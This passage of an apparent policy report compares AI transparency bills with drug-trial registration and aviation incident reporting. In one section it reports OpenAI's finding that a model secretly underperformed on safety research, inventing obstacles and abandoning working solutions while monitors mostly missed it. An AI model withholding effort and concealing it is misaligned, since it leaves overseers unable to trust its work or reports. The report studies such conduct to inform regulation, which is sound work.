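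Pre-emption would apparently begin on the day the bill became law, but companies would have a year to publish their first federal framework. In the meantime, California could not enforce its own requirement to publish one.

In September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), which had earlier called SB 53 inadequate as a federal standard, wrote to Senate leaders with a coalition that included Consumer Reports and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. The groups wanted Congress to set a minimum that states could add to, and opposed giving up strong state laws for weaker federal ones. They also wanted the government to write the safety standards and require independent audits. The FRONTIER Act partly meets their demands on standards and audits, but does the opposite of what they wanted on state law.

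### Other federal proposals

The AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, H.R. 8094, would cover models with more than 10 million monthly users and make their developers publish training data sources, safety-test results and known risks, according to Legisletter's *H.R. 8094*. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, would have a year to write the detailed rules. FedScoop reports that developers would have to document their testing before commercial release and remain transparent throughout the system's life. Fully open-source models would be exempt. The bill creates no new penalties, as the law firm Alston & Bird points out, and relies on the FTC's existing powers.

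This bill could make more test results public than the FRONTIER Act would, because it is not limited to catastrophic risk. It would miss models that companies keep for their own staff, because these will never have 10 million users. The bill's effect would also depend heavily on the agency. Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist at the FTC, thinks companies might welcome a federal standard but be wary of rules written by an agency that critics accuse of politicisation (Bloomberg Government's *AI Transparency Requirements Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework*).

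Four senators, Chris Coons, Katie Britt, Brian Schatz and James Lankford, introduced the AI Systems Transparency Act in September. It too would rely on the FTC to enforce disclosure requirements for certain AI companies (Gold, 2026, *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*). The disclosures would cover user data, safeguards and risks (Walter, 2026, *Sen. Britt backs bipartisan AI transparency legislation*). They would be public, which limits this bill as it does H.R. 8094, because companies will resist publishing details that they might give a regulator in confidence.

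A House bill of 25 June would instead require developers to report their models' dangerous capabilities, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). This approach is attractive because a company can discover a dangerous capability in testing, long before anything goes wrong. Senate negotiators have drafted a broader bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

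Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an outline in November that also goes well beyond disclosure. He proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators working inside the laboratories and government power to block risky training. A developer would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes regulation to serve itself, often by burdening smaller rivals.

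Sacks's objection has some force against waiting periods and government vetoes, since a rich company can survive a delay that might ruin a new one. It is weaker against disclosure duties like the FRONTIER Act's, which spare small developers and place the heaviest burdens on companies like Anthropic. Capture of disclosure rules would more likely take the form of a federal law that requires little and overrides stricter state laws, which is close to what the September coalition feared.

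None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026. H.R. 8094 went to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce on 26 March. The FRONTIER Act, now H.R. 9925, began with five cosponsors, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

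The White House has acted separately, issuing an executive order on AI security shortly before the June draft, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes. In September it announced an order on "super intelligence" together with an industry accord. An executive order can direct federal agencies, but it can make private companies disclose information only if an existing statute gives the president that power. President Biden's 2023 order relied on the Defense Production Act to demand safety-test results from developers. Executive orders are also easier to undo than duties enacted by Congress, and President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025.

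### What a report on internal models could contain

None of these proposals specifies what a company should disclose about the models it uses internally. Charnock and colleagues still offer the most specific guidance, with questions such as what proportion of changes to the training process an expert reviews.

Such questions are useful because they are hard to answer vaguely. If a company reported that experts had reviewed 70% of training changes in one quarter and 40% in the next, an official would see that human oversight was shrinking and could ask other companies for the same figure. A summary saying that "appropriate human review remains in place" could be true in both quarters.

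The FRONTIER Act does not require developers to answer any of these questions, and the Under Secretary might not be able to add them. The bill lets the Under Secretary demand "any additional information" in incident reports, but for the summaries of internal use, it mentions only rules about approaches, formats and procedures. A developer could argue that new questions concern content and so go beyond that power.

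Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed a more direct route in October. Its framework would require companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). Developers would file these disclosures confidentially every quarter. The requirement overlaps with the question about training changes and covers a subject on which companies now publish figures only voluntarily.

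Fixed questions do have a weakness, which is that officials can ask only about problems that somebody has already thought of.

### Would any of these rules have revealed GPT-6 Astra's underperformance?

In November 2026 OpenAI reported a problem that few people would have listed in advance. Its staff had noticed GPT-6 Astra abandoning working solutions and inventing obstacles when it helped with some safety research. OpenAI then gave the model matched coding tasks, framed either as safety research or as capabilities research, which aims to make models more powerful. The model completed about 10% of the graded items under the safety framing and about 16% under the capabilities framing. The older GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap.

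The model did not disclose that it was doing worse work, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the behaviour. The drop in quality was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the tasks, and OpenAI thought an open refusal would arguably have been right in many cases, such as requests to teach models to evade monitors. Still, a company that relies on a model to build safeguards needs to know if the model is withholding effort without disclosing it. OpenAI published the finding voluntarily. Whether a law would have required it to do so depends on which kind of report the finding belongs in.

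A finding that a model underperforms on coding tasks would most obviously belong in the report that accompanies a new model. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act both require this report to cover assessments of catastrophic risk. Underperformance could contribute to a disaster if it left a safeguard weak and another model later exploited the weakness. One could also describe secretly doing poor work as "evading the control" of the developer, which both texts list as a route to catastrophe. But a company could honestly regard the link as too remote and leave the finding out.

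OpenAI published the finding after it released GPT-6 Astra. If it also made the discovery after release, neither text would have required it to revise the model's transparency report, because that duty arises only when a company deploys a new or substantially modified model.

The confidential reports on internal use fit this case better, since the problem arose when OpenAI's own staff used the model. Under SB 53, the finding could have reached California's Office of Emergency Services within about three months. Under the federal bill, it could have reached the Under Secretary on a similar schedule, along with any state attorney general who had asked for the reports. The public would not have learned of it in either case. Officials would have learned of it only if OpenAI had decided that it belonged in an assessment of catastrophic risk and was important enough to include in the summary.

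The EU code is the most likely route to a regulator, because its model report covers both loss of control and the use of a model to develop or oversee others. A signatory must also update the report if it has reason to think that its case for accepting the risks no longer holds, and must update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months. If OpenAI had known of the gap before release, the AI Office should have received the result and some random samples of the model's work, provided the tests were part of OpenAI's systemic risk evaluation. If OpenAI had learned of the gap after release, the office might not have received the result for months. Even under the code, the company judges whether a gap of six percentage points undermines its case, and the public might not see even a summary.

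Incident reporting would have been faster, if it applied. Both American texts cover a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, and inventing obstacles is deceptive. But they exclude behaviour in an evaluation designed to produce it, which probably rules out the matched coding tasks. What staff saw in their ordinary work would count only if OpenAI accepted two disputable claims. The first is that the model was trying to defeat its controls, when it may simply have been avoiding work it disliked. The second is that this demonstrated a material increase in catastrophic risk.

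The FRONTIER Act might also cover the underperformance, because it counts any "loss of control" as an incident even if nobody is harmed. A model that secretly withholds effort is arguably outside its developer's control, but the phrase more naturally describes a model that has escaped or that no one can stop. On the broader reading, OpenAI's 72-hour period could have started when staff had seen enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident had occurred, perhaps well before anyone measured the gap. The EU's rules on serious incidents would not apply, because the underperformance caused none of the harms they list.

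So the EU code might well have brought the finding to a regulator, and the two American texts might have brought a condensed version, but none of the three would clearly have made OpenAI publish it. H.R. 8094 might have, although it was written with consumer products in mind. If enough people used the model, the bill's duty to publish "known risks" throughout a system's life could cover a flaw that the company discovered after release, but only if the FTC defined a known risk broadly.

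### A safety method that rivals could use

Suppose OpenAI then found a change to training that closed the gap, and the same change worked on other companies' models. This discovery would be more valuable to the public than the original finding, since every developer could use it, but these laws would be less likely to require its disclosure.

OpenAI might have to mention the method if it adopted it. SB 53 requires a framework to describe how the company approaches its safeguards, and the FRONTIER Act's transparency report must cover steps taken under the framework. A sentence such as "we train our models to give equal effort to safety research" might satisfy both without letting a rival reproduce the technique. If OpenAI included the details, it could redact them as a trade secret under either text. Under the federal bill, it could also call them a risk-prevention mechanism, which seems to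 fit a safety method exactly. The Under Secretary would receive the full text but would have to keep it confidential. The EU's AI Office would probably receive a fuller description in the model report, but it could not simply pass a company's trade secrets to competitors.

The FRONTIER Act requires frameworks to incorporate "widely-accepted" industry practices. This could help a published method spread, but not a secret one, because a secret method cannot become widely accepted.

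If OpenAI tested the method and then shelved it, perhaps because it made the model slower, it would not clearly have to disclose this in any report. Nor would it clearly have to disclose a method that failed, although a record of the failure could save other laboratories months of work. A company's account of how it manages its own risks doesn't include techniques it doesn't use. Lawmakers who want to spread safety methods would need to create a separate duty to share them and decide what the company that paid for the research receives in return.

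## Medicines: registering trials in advance and publishing the results

Most AI disclosure rules let a company see a result before deciding whether it belongs in a report. Drug companies were long similarly free to choose which of their clinical trials to publish. Lawmakers responded by requiring them to register each trial publicly around the time it starts and to post the results by a deadline, whether or not the treatment worked.

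These rules address selective reporting, the practice of publishing favourable results and leaving out unfavourable ones. It is usually hard to measure because outsiders can't count studies they don't know exist. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner and colleagues, 2008) measured it using the files of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell a medicine in the United States. A company seeking approval must give the FDA the results of all its trials of the drug, including unpublished ones. The researchers searched the journals for each of 74 trials in the FDA's reviews, which covered 12 antidepressants and 12,564 patients.

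| What happened to the trial | FDA considered it positive | FDA considered it negative or questionable |
|---|---|---|
| Published in line with the FDA's view | 37 | 3 |
| Published as if positive | n/a | 11 |
| Not published | 1 | 22 |

Published papers covered 51 of the 74 trials, and 94% of those appeared positive. The FDA judged only 51% of all 74 to be positive. The drugs' average benefit over a placebo also looked 32% larger in the published papers than in the FDA's data, and the gap for individual drugs ranged from 11% to 69%. Turner and colleagues could not tell whether companies had failed to submit papers or journals had rejected them.

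The eleven trials in the middle row were published in misleading papers. *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy* examined the same 74 trials and 31 newer ones, and describes how negative trials were made to look positive. Some papers left out unfavourable outcomes, and others replaced the trial's main outcome with a secondary one that had gone better. This is easy because trials measure many outcomes. If a drug does nothing and researchers check twenty unrelated outcomes, about one will pass the usual test of statistical significance by chance.

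Antidepressants are the best-known example, but the review *Reporting bias in medical research* found the problem in 40 medical conditions. Reporting bias can also hide harm. According to *Beyond Trial Registration* (Sim and Detmer, 2005), GlaxoSmithKline settled a $2.5 million lawsuit in 2004 over suppressed trial results showing that its antidepressant Paxil increased suicidal thoughts in children. Critics also accused Merck of withholding evidence that its painkiller Vioxx raised the risk of heart disease, the danger that led to the drug's withdrawal. These two cases are closer to AI safety findings than the antidepressant study is, because they concerned whether a product was dangerous.

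### How the American rules work

In 1997 Congress ordered a public register of trials, ClinicalTrials.gov. In 2005 a group of leading medical journals began refusing to publish new trials unless researchers had registered them before enrolling patients. Section 801 of the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007 (FDAAA) widened the legal duty to register and added a duty to post results. The detailed rule that settled which trials the law covered took effect only in 2017, so for ten years sponsors (the companies or institutions responsible for trials) could disagree about whether the law applied to them.

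A sponsor must register a trial within 21 days of enrolling the first participant. The entry describes the trial's purpose, its design and who can take part. It also names any secondary outcomes and the primary outcome, which is the measure that will decide whether the treatment worked. The law exempts feasibility studies of medical devices and Phase 1 trials, which are small, early tests of a treatment.

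The results are due one year after the primary completion date, when researchers examine the last participant for the primary outcome. The sponsor posts them as tables in the register, whether or not a journal accepts a paper. The sponsor can get a delay if the FDA has not yet approved the product or the new use the trial is testing.

If the results do not appear, the FDA can send the sponsor a private warning, called a Pre-Notice, which gives it 30 days to fix the problem. The FDA can then publish a Notice of Noncompliance, which gives the sponsor another 30 days. After that it may seek a fine of up to $10,000 for all the violations in a proceeding, plus up to $10,000 for each further day, according to Clinical Research News' *FDA Releases Civil Money Penalties Procedures For Not Posting Clinical Trials, Results* (2020). The National Institutes of Health, the government's main funder of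 medical research, can also withhold grants from sponsors that did not report earlier trials.

Registration makes the duty to post results much easier to enforce. An unregistered trial that nobody publishes may leave no public trace, but once a trial is in the register, anyone can work out when its results are due and see whether they are missing. The University of Oxford's Bennett Institute for Applied Data Science does this with a website that lists overdue trials and ranks sponsors, because the FDA does not publicly track compliance. Readers can also compare a paper with the register entry to see whether the primary outcome has changed. Outsiders cannot make either check on AI companies because they have no list of the tests those companies have run.

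Late registration loses much of this benefit, because a sponsor that has already seen its data can choose the primary outcome that looks best. *Association between trial registration and treatment effect estimates* (Dechartres, Ravaud and colleagues, 2016) checked 322 trials from medical reviews, about half of which had begun before the journals' 2005 deadline. Sponsors had registered 225 of the trials, but only 74 of those by around the start of the trial, and 54 after collecting the main data. *Discrepancies between pre-specified and reported primary outcomes* found a better record among 362 more recent trials, published in gastroenterology and liver journals between 2017 and 2021. Researchers had registered 86% of them, though a fifth of those late.

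### How many sponsors comply

*Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020) reports the first full audit of compliance with the 2017 rule. The audit included every trial on the register that met the rule's own criteria, except those with official permission to delay. By 16 September 2019, results were due for 4,209 trials. Sponsors had submitted results on time for 1,722 of them (41%) and late for another 964. They had submitted nothing for the remaining 1,523, and the proportion complying had not risen since July 2018.

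Companies' odds of reporting results on time were about three times those of universities and other sponsors outside industry and government. Trials sponsored by the US government had the lowest compliance, at 31%. Sponsors with many registered trials did much better than those with few, so many of the missing results probably reflect poor organisation more than concealment. But once a trial was overdue, companies were more likely than other sponsors to leave it unreported, and some companies may have had results they preferred not to publish.

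Results missing from the register may be available elsewhere. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* followed 1,091 trials that reached their primary completion dates between 2014 and 2017, probably including many that the law did not cover. Within five years, 46% had results in the register, but 81% had reported results somewhere. A doctor looking for those results might still have had to wait years and then find a paper that did not mention the trial's registration number.

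The newest American figure comes from the FDA (2026), which found no results for 29.6% of the studies that the law very probably covers. The 2019 audit found 36%, so reporting may have improved, but the two analyses used different methods and the FDA did not say how many results arrived late. On 30 March 2026 the agency sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers, responsible for over 3,000 trials. Its commissioner, Marty Makary, accused companies of "suppressing unfavorable clinical trial results", but the FDA's figure does not show whether the missing results were unfavorable.

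Formal enforcement has been rare. A July 2026 copy of the FDA's public list shows eight Notices of Noncompliance, the earliest from April 2021, and no fines. *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data* (Russo, 2026) reports that the agency sent two more in October, to Duchesnay and Addex Pharma, for a total of at least ten in more than five years. A sponsor that ignored a notice for a year could in theory owe more than $3 million, but its chance of receiving one is tiny.

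The few notices seem to work. The campaign group UAEM describes them as highly successful in getting sponsors to comply, and the FDA's list shows a response letter in six of the eight cases. A notice is also embarrassing because it stays public permanently, even after the sponsor has posted its results, according to CU Anschutz's *Q & A*, a guide from the University of Colorado's medical campus. The FDA's 2024 reply to UAEM records that the group asked it to publish the earlier private warnings too, arguing that public attention would make enforcement more effective. Publishing them would take little work. The American experience suggests that, for AI laws, regular checks for missing reports matter at least as much as the maximum fines, which have drawn much of the attention.

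### The European register and the release of clinical reports

Compliance has also been poor in the European Union. In *Compliance with requirement to report results on the EU Clinical Trials Register* (2018), Goldacre, DeVito and colleagues checked 7,274 trials that were required to post results within 12 months of completion, and found results for about half. The EU has since introduced a new register under a new law. In May 2026 the campaign group TranspariMED publicised an academic study that found that half of trials were breaking that law too.

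*European Medicines Agency takes multiple steps to improve clinical trial reporting*, by the group's Bruckner (2026), reports that the European Medicines Agency (EMA) then responded quickly to pressure. Twenty health groups wrote to the agency in June, and it announced changes in July. It now publishes quarterly figures on how many trials have reported results. In the September figures, results were missing for less than 10% of the trials that should have reported them.

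The two figures may be compatible, because a sponsor that posts its results late has broken the law, but its results are no longer missing. Outsiders also can't see all the extensions that regulators have granted. Neither figure is a good measure of the quality of what sponsors post. Bruckner notes that regulators do not appear to check whether the documents sponsors upload contain everything the law requires, and that some lack basic outcome data. National regulators have to enforce the law, and until recently one of them could not tell which results were overdue.

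Europe discloses more of the evidence behind drug approvals than the United States does. The FDA publishes its own reviews of the drugs it approves. In 2016 the EMA began publishing the clinical reports that companies submit with their applications, with personal data and some commercial information removed. It suspended the policy for most medicines in 2018 and began to restore it in 2023, and companies have gone to court to stop the release of such documents. A clinical report can run to thousands of pages and explains, for example, how the analysis accounted for patients who dropped out. Outsiders can use this detail to check the analysis, while a register entry mainly shows them the results.

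### Whether registration changed the results

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examines 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 showed a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 published from 2000 onwards. Researchers had registered all of the later trials before publication and none of the earlier ones.

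Registration could explain this drop if earlier researchers had measured many outcomes and emphasised the most favourable. Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on a heart-related outcome other than the main one. If researchers had been able to present that outcome as the main one, the later trials might have looked about as successful as the earlier ones.

Kaplan and Irvin also tested other explanations. The later trials might have found less benefit if they had compared new drugs with effective older ones, but the share using a placebo had barely changed, from 60% to 64%. Journals' preference for positive results would have made the reported benefit larger. Better ordinary care for heart patients, which leaves a new drug less room to help, is harder to rule out. The institute had also become more involved in designing the trials.

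The paper acknowledges that it cannot show that registration caused the change. Every later trial was registered and no earlier one was, so the study cannot separate the effect of registration from that of anything else that changed around 2000. Twelve of the 25 later trials also first received funding before Congress ordered the register in 1997. Registration could not have influenced the original design of those trials, though it could still have made it harder for the researchers to switch outcomes when they wrote up the results. Many of the later trials appeared before the 2007 law, so the study is evidence about registration and the research culture around it, not about deadlines or fines.

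Studies of the 2007 law itself point to a smaller improvement. *Association of the FDA Amendment Act with trial registration* examined 183 trials behind new heart and diabetes drugs that the FDA approved between 2005 and 2014. Companies registered all of the trials conducted after the law, up from 70% before it, and published 97%, up from 89%. The published conclusions matched the FDA's view in 97% of cases, up from 84%. But the FDA considered 91% of the later trials positive, compared with 76% of the earlier ones, so companies also had fewer bad results to misreport. *Registration, results reporting, and publication bias of clinical trials supporting FDA approval*, a study of 142 trials of drugs for psychiatric and neurological conditions, found that after the law companies no longer favoured positive trials when deciding what to publish. According to the paper, the law probably helped,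 but other changes may have contributed.

Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) repeated the antidepressant study with 30 trials of four drugs approved between 2008 and 2013. The share of negative trials that companies reported accurately had risen from 11% to 47%, and the exaggeration of the drugs' benefits had halved. Eight negative trials were still unpublished or reported misleadingly. Five of these, all trials of vilazodone, never appeared in a journal, and the study lists no registration numbers for them. A search of the public register would not have revealed that their results were missing. The researchers knew about them only because the company had reported them to the FDA.

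Comparing trials from the same period avoids some of the weaknesses of before-and-after studies. Dechartres and colleagues compared trials of the same treatment and found that those with late or no registration tended to report larger benefits, with odds ratios (a measure of a treatment's effect) 19% more favourable on average. But the margin of error just included no difference, and smaller or weaker trials may be both less likely to have been registered on time and more likely to produce exaggerated results. Together, the studies make it likely that registration and the duty to report have reduced selective reporting, but they do not establish by how much.

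### What the regulator sees before approval

The antidepressant studies were possible because the FDA had a more complete record of the trials than the public did. The agency knew about the negative trials when it approved the drugs, but doctors who relied on journals saw almost entirely positive results. A regulator can therefore make a sound decision from a confidential report while everyone else remains misinformed.

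Even requesting the FDA's records did not always supply the missing results. *Initial Severity and Antidepressant Benefits* used freedom of information law to obtain the agency's reviews of six antidepressants. The reviews left out patients' average improvement in nine trials, none of which had shown a significant benefit. The paper found figures for four of these trials in GlaxoSmithKline's online register. The FDA has recently become more open and now publishes its letters explaining why it has not approved a drug. A lawyer quoted in *Expert*, a report from the regulatory affairs society RAPS, argues that publishing them breaks the agency's own rules.

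Companies give the FDA such full files because they cannot sell a drug without its approval, and the agency can refuse an application that lacks a trial it considers necessary. This is a much stronger incentive than the fine for failing to post results on the register, which the FDA has apparently never imposed.

The FDA has less leverage once a drug is on sale. *The Drugs and Devices Have Been on the Market for Years* (Hilzenrath, 2026) reports that many of the studies the FDA has ordered companies to do after approval are behind schedule or overdue. But research described in RAPS's *Study* (July 2026) found that companies had completed the required studies for nearly nine in ten of the drugs it examined, and had published most of the results. Companies may eventually finish most of these studies, but patients use the drugs before the studies are done.

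American AI law is more like trial registration than drug approval. SB 53 lets a developer release a model without an official first judging the evidence, and the FRONTIER Act would not change that. The draft Senate bill that would let the government block unsafe models is closer to the FDA's power over drugs. A regulator that can block a model could probably obtain much fuller test results than one that can only fine companies for leaving them out.

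### What an AI evaluation register would record

A register of AI safety tests would apply the same idea to developers. Before starting an important test, a company would record:

- the exact version of the model, and whether its safeguards would be switched on
- the danger the test is meant to detect
- the tasks, the number of attempts and the method of scoring them
- the main measure, and the result that would count as a warning
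- who will run the test, and when the results are due.

Afterwards it would add the result on the main measure and explain any changes to the plan. If it had abandoned the test, it would have to say so.

With a register, the hypothetical developer whose model gave dangerous help with a pathogen in four out of a hundred attempts would have promised in advance to report the number of dangerous answers. Readers could then see that a summary without that number was incomplete. The register would not have to be fully public. The test tasks might help an attacker, so a company could give them to a regulator and publish only the subject of the test and the date its results were due.

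If OpenAI had registered its matched coding tasks for GPT-6 Astra before running them, it would have had to report the result. But its staff first noticed the model's underperformance in their ordinary work, which a register of planned tests would not cover. Medicine needs separate systems for reporting side effects for much the same reason.

The volume of AI testing would also strain a register. In September 2019 ClinicalTrials.gov listed 316,342 trials from around the world. Anthropic's July 2026 review alone covered about 141,000 test runs. A single run is more like one patient than one trial, so the comparison overstates the burden, but someone would have to decide how many runs make up a test. Developers also test continuously while a model is still changing, and they often alter the tasks or the scoring partway through after finding a mistake. Requiring a new entry for every change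 would fill the register with entries that nobody read, but allowing changes without one would let a company keep adjusting a test until the result looked reassuring. Researchers running a clinical trial must document departures from its written protocol, but most AI tests have no comparably fixed plan.

Regulators could require companies to register only the tests they rely on when they decide to release a model or use it internally. Early experiments would be exempt, much as Phase 1 trials are. This would keep the number of entries manageable and might make a reporting duty less likely to discourage testing, but some of the most worrying findings would probably come from the exempt experiments.

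Cheating would also be much easier than with drug trials. A drug company can't secretly run a large trial to learn the answer and then register a second one, because a trial takes years and involves hundreds of patients and their doctors. An AI developer could run a test in an afternoon, see that the model fails, change the tasks and register the version it expects to pass, and the public entry would look proper. To catch this, an official or independent verifier would need the developer's complete test logs, including runs made before registration.

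## Aviation: mandatory incident reports and protected voluntary ones

Many faults first show up in ordinary use, not in planned tests. Aviation regulators learn about them through mandatory and voluntary reports. Manufacturers and airlines must report certain failures within days. Pilots, controllers and mechanics can voluntarily report mistakes, including their own, under rules that hide their names and usually spare them punishment. If there is an accident, an agency separate from the regulator investigates it and publishes its findings.

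The voluntary channel began in response to the crash of TWA Flight 514 on 1 December 1974. On the way into Dulles airport, near Washington, the crew misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. The plane hit a mountaintop, and everyone on board died. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake there and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), there was no system for warning other airlines' pilots. An AI company that finds a fault its rivals' models may share is in much the same position as United was.

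### What manufacturers and airlines must report

Under US aviation regulations (14 CFR 21.3), a company that holds the approval for an aircraft design must report any defect that it determines has caused one of the events listed in the rule. These include fires caused by equipment failure and flight-control faults that interfere with normal control of the aircraft. ARSA (2023), the trade association for aircraft repair stations, reproduces the rule in its training material.

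Suppose an airliner's software pushes the nose down without a command from the pilots, and the crew recovers. Once the manufacturer determines that a defect caused this, it has 24 hours to tell the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The airline must file its own report within 96 hours, according to ARSA's *FAA Issues InFO on Service Difficulty Reports*. The FAA collects these reports centrally under its *Order 8010.2A* (2024), and the public can search the airlines' reports. If FAA engineers think other aircraft have the same fault, the agency can order every operator of that model to fix it. The FAA can also use a mandatory report as evidence against the company that filed it.

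The manufacturer's 24 hours start only when it determines that the failure occurred, so the deadline depends on its own judgement. ARSA notes that the manufacturer also need not report a failure that it blames on improper maintenance or use. SB 53's 15-day deadline has a similar weakness because it runs from discovery.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2014) also places the duty on individuals. Pilots, engineers and controllers have 72 hours to report events on a set list, and their employer then has another 72 hours to inform the national authority. If the employer finds a safety risk, it must send the authority a preliminary analysis within 30 days and normally a final one within three months. The regulation protects people who make mandatory reports as well as voluntary ones, except in cases of wilful misconduct or "manifest, severe and serious disregard of an obvious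 risk".

Accidents go to a different body, which in the United States is the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). The NTSB has no power to regulate airlines, so it does not have to defend earlier decisions about them. It investigates about 1,200 aviation accidents and incidents a year, bringing in the manufacturer, the airline, the unions and the FAA as "parties" who supply technical knowledge but do not write the conclusions. American law bars anyone suing for damages from using the board's report as evidence, so companies have less reason to fight over its wording.

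These arrangements follow Annex 13 to the international convention on civil aviation, under which the sole purpose of an investigation is to prevent accidents, not to assign blame. The annex recommends publishing a final report within twelve months where possible (Wood, 2026, *NTSB Final Report*).

### How a voluntary report travels

The FAA launched a voluntary reporting programme in 1975. A year later it handed the job to NASA, because pilots were unlikely to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) has run since April 1976. It now generally receives more than 10,000 reports a month, and has received over 2.3 million in total. In February 2026 it received 8,846, including 4,695 from airline and air taxi pilots, 266 from controllers and 260 from mechanics.

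Suppose a pilot accidentally descends below the altitude a controller assigned. The pilot sends NASA a form with a detachable strip for name and address. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts screen the report within five working days, and one may call the pilot to clarify details. If the report describes a continuing hazard, such as a confusing chart, NASA sends an alert, without the pilot's name, to whoever can correct it. NASA then returns the strip to the pilot as proof of filing and destroys the original report. An anonymous version may go into a database that anyone can search.

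If the FAA learns of the mistake from another source, such as radar, it can still record a violation. But it won't fine the pilot or suspend the licence if four conditions hold:

- the violation was inadvertent
- it did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence
- the FAA has not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years
- the pilot sent the report within 10 days of the violation, or of when he or she should have become aware of it.

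Airlines run similar schemes, called Aviation Safety Action Programs. At PSA Airlines, for example, a committee from the airline, the pilots' union and the FAA reviews each report. Because the regulator sees these reports, the main protection against publicity is a federal rule, 14 CFR Part 193. The FAA can designate information as protected if people provide it voluntarily and disclosure would discourage them from doing so, among other conditions. The FAA then refuses freedom of information requests for the protected information. It also resists subpoenas unless a court orders release or the FAA and the submitter both agree to it, according to eCFR's *What does it mean for the FAA to designate information as protected?* Other agencies can receive the information only after promising in writing to protect it.

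Under the federal regulation *Will the FAA ever disclose information that is designated as protected*, the FAA can reveal protected information to fix a hazard that remains uncorrected or to pursue a crime, and it can publish an anonymous summary to justify a new rule. Protection covers only the submitted copy, so the FAA can release the same facts if it obtains them another way. Part 193 does not itself prevent punishment, which each programme covers in separate rules.

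### The Boeing 737 MAX

None of these channels revealed the fault behind two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, in October 2018 and March 2019, which killed 346 people. Boeing had added software called MCAS, which relied on a single sensor at a time and could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. In both crashes the sensor gave a false reading, and the software repeatedly pushed the nose down while the crew tried to raise it.

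Boeing originally designed MCAS for rare high-speed manoeuvres, then extended it to low speeds and made it more powerful. The FAA group that decided what training pilots needed did not learn of this change and agreed to leave MCAS out of the manuals. In a January 2021 settlement worth more than $2.5 billion, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the group. A jury later acquitted one of them of fraud. The settlement also recorded that other Boeing staff had told FAA officials outside the group about the change.

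Boeing had a commercial reason to keep training requirements low. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed time in a simulator. The House Transportation Committee's 2020 investigation also found that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to a false MCAS activation in a simulator and had judged the result catastrophic. Boeing did not report this to the FAA.

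Incident reporting rules could not have revealed these findings, because nothing had yet gone wrong in service. The test result resembles an unfavourable AI evaluation because the company had evidence of danger before any customer used the product. Later disclosure was not enough to prevent the second crash. After the first, the FAA estimated that without a fix the fleet might have about fifteen more fatal crashes over its lifetime, but it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software.

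Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Companies seeking or holding approval for a large airliner must now give the FAA:

- the design, purpose and possible failures of any system that can change the aircraft's flight path or airspeed, or operate a safety-critical control, without a command from the crew
- equivalent details for the autopilot and automatic throttle
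- any failure or condition that the company expects to have hazardous or catastrophic results
- any handling problem that would break the rules if software did not correct it
- a safety assessment of these systems.

The company must also report new information that would materially change what it submitted. Flight manuals must describe systems like MCAS and explain what to do if they fail. A company that knowingly breaks the disclosure rules faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation.

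The fine is about the same as SB 53's, but the duty is much more specific. Boeing could have described MCAS in one bland sentence under a rule that required a summary of its approach to safety. Under the 2020 law, it would have to explain what the software can do and how it can fail. But lawmakers could write this list of required disclosures because they knew what had gone wrong, and the next failure may involve something not on it.

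### The collision near Reagan National Airport

On the night of 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter and a PSA Airlines jet collided over the Potomac River, half a mile from Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people aboard the two aircraft. The helicopter was following a published route that passed under the approach to one of the runways. A helicopter at the route's maximum altitude of 200 feet might be only about 75 feet below a landing airliner.

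In this case the authorities already had the data, and people had also reported close calls. According to the NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), airliners and helicopters near the airport came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other 15,214 times between October 2021 and December 2024, which was 1.6% of commercial operations there. Many of these encounters were probably lawful and uneventful, because pilots are allowed to keep their distance by sight. But in 85 of them the aircraft were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet apart vertically.

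| System | Period | Reports about the airport | Airplane–helicopter close calls | Who could see the reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline pilots' voluntary programme | February 2020 to October 2024 | 16,116 | 85 | Airlines; shared analysis programme |
| Controllers' voluntary programme | January 2011 to August 2023 | 520 | 26 | FAA air traffic staff; shared analysis programme |
| Controllers' mandatory reports | March 2013 to March 2024 | 172,518 | 90 | FAA air traffic staff; shared analysis programme |
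| NASA's ASRS | 1988 to 2024 | n/a | 33 | Public |
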